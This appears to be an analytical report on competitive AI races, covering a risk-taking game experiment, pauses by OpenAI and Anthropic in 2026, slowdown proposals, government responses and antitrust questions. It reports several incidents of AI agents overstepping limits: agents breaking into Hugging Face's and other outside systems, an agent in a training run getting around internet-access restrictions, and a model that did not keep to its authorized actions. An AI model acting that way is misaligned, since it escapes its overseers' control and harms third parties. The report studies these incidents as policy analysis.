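*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which later reproduced the game, gives its payoffs. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe move would expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose the unsafe move would expect about 61 each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Players who responded mainly to risk should therefore have been much more careful when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent.

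Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypotheses that people would play more safely when the risk was greater and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players often chose the unsafe move even at the highest risk.

Players were also more likely to make an unsafe move just after their opponent had made one. For players who were level and had just played safely, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe choice by roughly 80 to 90 percent. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, which fits the argument that fear of losing drives competitors to hurry.

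The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen the safe move, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. Players who had just made an unsafe move did not become more careful when they were ahead. The experimenters didn't assign the positions at random. People often fell behind because they had played safely, so leaders and trailing players may have differed from the start.

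The experiment can't show the effect of adding rivals, because every race had two players. In addition, a player who lost everything did not harm the opponent, so the experiment left out the shared catastrophe that makes firms race for a prize of negative value in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Pham and colleagues extended the game to up to five companies, with language models as the players. Unsafe choices did not become steadily more or less common as companies were added, and the pattern differed between language models. Many models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoff. Some also changed their choices when the researchers described the same game differently. These results are weak evidence of how language models would behave in a real race, and even weaker evidence of how companies would behave.

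Adding players also changed the payoff of each choice, because more companies had to share the same benefit each round. When everyone played safely, each company earned 1 point a round with two players but lost 0.2 points with five. A language model that took more risks in the larger group might have been responding to these lower earnings rather than to the number of rivals.

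## Attempts by rival AI labs to slow down together

In most formal models of AI races, close rivals find it hard to slow down. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level in capability, yet each paused some of its work, and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower progress. If competition alone set the pace, no company would have paused voluntarily, and any that did would have fallen behind.

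### What the companies paused

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It stopped all internal work on the model except work that met stricter controls. On 18 August it announced the two August pauses in the table, and it later gave their dates in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had found that its own models had entered outside systems during tests, and on 31 August it described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

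| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Work on GPT-6 Astra under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The release of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | External tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | The release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
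| OpenAI, September | Training and testing its most capable models, and letting them use tools | Less than eight weeks, at least in part | Sales of models already released |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | Sales of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Research and the use of existing models |
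| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Sales of models already released |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's limits on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had extended the pause to its other work with its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. By 17 November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which uses software tools on behalf of customers, so at least part of the pause had ended.

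On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Giving up a model so close to release was probably expensive, but customers soon had a replacement that was no weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 17 to 47 days after the planned date, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached the critical level for hacking, and that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

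Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint, because the company says no accident prompted it. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

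### Proposals for a joint slowdown

In July, before the first of these pauses, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This is direct testimony from people who know the companies well that rivalry speeds up AI, although it also gives their employers an excuse for not slowing down alone.

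Amodei took up the statement's title in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that extra time would be useful now because current models behave badly in ways researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

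Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

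A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. The second step needs cooperation from the company's main rivals and, for some kinds of limit, the government. Amodei did not want to wait for laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

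His rivals responded the same day. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Business Standard reports that Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

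These statements endorsed an idea, and only Altman's included a specific promise. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Nobody specified a speed, a date or a penalty, whereas the countries that signed the Washington naval treaty had agreed on limits to warship tonnage.

The evaluators have since begun work, but with less access than the companies promised. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI has announced a form of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither arrangement gives evaluators full employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. This weakens the plan, because a joint limit would do little if nobody could check whether rivals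 were obeying it. Fudenberg and Koh's model also finds that firms have more difficulty pausing together when they can hide their progress.

### A waiting period for new models

In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for five kinds of rule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them:

- risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models
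- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside the companies
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for any new model that advances the frontier, but exempts safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating too far.

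Waiting a fixed time before using each new model to help build the next has a larger proportional effect when development is faster. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days to build and depends fully on help from the previous one. A 14-day wait then makes each cycle 8 percent longer. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would make it 47 percent longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it three to four times as long. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because older models could keep helping during the wait.

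Anthropic's own rule therefore does little to slow the company down now. It also puts the company at little disadvantage, but that disadvantage could become very large if AI research became much more automated and rivals used their new models immediately. That may be why Amodei wants a law to impose the longer wait on everyone.

Amodei's proposal drew criticism from opposite directions. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who thinks Amodei gives too much power to regulators and says little about how to keep them honest. He also argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

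### What governments did

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's first essay. On 14 September he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

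That same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Amodei says it calls for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. It could therefore help with checking, but it leaves companies free to respond by doing more capability research, as they do in Gan's model.

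Congress had passed none of the proposed limits when Amodei published his second essay. One bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the event of an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could stop a dangerous project, but it would not limit the pace of the whole industry. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside his own company.

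At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 25 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November. China said it would be in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which quotes both governments' statements.

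Neither statement mentions slowing down, and the channel is meant for accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder.

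It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In his 30 November essay, Amodei praised the White House for the incident channel and for encouraging further cooperation, but both dated from September. In early December there was still no sign of a joint limit on AI development.

The dialogue also depends on the wider relationship between the US and China. It was one part of an eight-point agreement that included tariff cuts and a trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the two countries had extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

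### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, so a joint slowdown could be illegal even if every company wanted to prevent a disaster. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic had tentatively suggested a coordinated pause. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation. An existing law protects some joint research but would only partly cover a pacing agreement.

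On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. They claim the companies had already illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through their public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The lawsuit relies on the idea that competition speeds up AI. The plaintiffs say the companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". If competition did not speed up progress, replacing it with an agreement would not deprive subscribers of faster progress.

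They seem to have little evidence of an actual agreement. The companies praised one another's ideas in public and promised similar outside checks, but none of them is known to have promised a rival that it would train more slowly. Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin work on safety assurance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That suggests he meant measures each company could take without agreeing on a common speed.

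The cartel objection would still be serious if the companies did set a common speed. Companies in an expensive race could save money by slowing down together even if their product were harmless. They could buy fewer chips, keep each model on sale for longer and worry less about being overtaken. Their support for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real. But judging a slowdown only by its effect on customers would ignore the many other people a catastrophe would harm.

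One answer is to involve the government. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, discusses a coalition of technology companies for defending against AI hacking and warns that it must not become a front for an illegal cartel. ProMarket also notes that companies can ask the Justice Department for an opinion on a planned collaboration. AI labs could do this for a pacing agreement, though the department reports to a president who opposes slowing down. A law that limited every lab to the same pace would make a private agreement unnecessary, but Le Pogam's worry about established companies writing the rules would remain.

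### Did the pace change?

The companies released their best models at least as often after July as before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which had come 133 days after the company's previous record-setting model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 no more than 77 days later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon.

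These models were also clearly better than those of early September. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an index. Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, so by mid-November all three leading companies had passed OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 57.

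Releases show the effects of a pause only after a delay, however. Companies probably did much of the training for the autumn's models before the pauses, and Anthropic's postponed training run will affect models that come out in 2027. The pauses may also have made the autumn's releases slightly later or weaker than they would have been, which nobody can observe directly.

There is little sign that any company sped up because a rival had paused. Google's burst of releases came while OpenAI was recovering from its September pause, but Google had announced the first Gemini 4 model by 30 September, days after OpenAI stopped work, so it must have done most of the training before the pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra during Anthropic's training delay, but it could hardly have planned the release around the delay, which Anthropic did not announce until almost two weeks after the launch.

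The rivals did not wait for each other. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Hassabis had welcomed Amodei's plan, but Google seems not to have announced a pause comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only modestly when one of three laboratories does. The events of autumn 2026 are consistent with that result, but also with rivals not responding at all.

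Anthropic could delay by six weeks and stay ahead of most of its followers because their gap to the leaders is much larger than that. At the recent public trend of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points, or 3.2 if progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. In the summer, the companies ranked below OpenAI and Anthropic trailed them by 5 to 7 points. The actual loss may be smaller, since Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods before training starts in January. But even 1.6 points is enough to lose the lead to a rival at the same level. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

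### Investors and restraint

The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI gave both companies a reason to keep releasing models, because a company that wants a high share price has to persuade investors that it will keep growing. xAI had raised $20 billion to build AI faster.

Anthropic's listing is a small test of whether investors punish restraint. Its shares began trading in November at an offer price of $83 and fell below that within days. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, they were up about 8 percent in early trading, at $98.85. Many things affect the price of a newly listed share, and some investors may not yet have read the essay, so this shows at most that the announcement caused no immediate collapse.

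Less reassuringly, Anthropic had been due to start training in November but announced the delay only after its shares were trading. It kept selling its existing models, so the delay did not immediately reduce its income. Investors might react differently to a pause long enough for customers to leave.

### Two ways to read the pauses

The pauses count against the simplest picture of a race, in which no company can ever risk stopping. OpenAI withheld a nearly finished model while Anthropic and Google were releasing theirs. Anthropic postponed a training run although it had no legal duty to do so and, by its own account, had not had an accident itself. Neither company waited for its rivals to promise to do the same, and both were still in the leading group at the end of November.

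But nearly all the pauses followed accidents or alarming test results, and the ones with known end dates lasted weeks. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop after its agents broke into other organizations' systems, since another break-in could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits or new regulation. A company in a race will still pause to fix problems when continuing would damage its own business, even without concern for the industry as a whole or an agreement with rivals.

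The second reading fits more of the evidence, with Anthropic's November delay as the main exception. Even that delay was about an eighth as long as the shorter of the two periods Amodei said would make a real difference. The events also show little about a joint slowdown, because no one tried one. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused on their own terms and at different times, and no rival had promised to wait for Anthropic until January.
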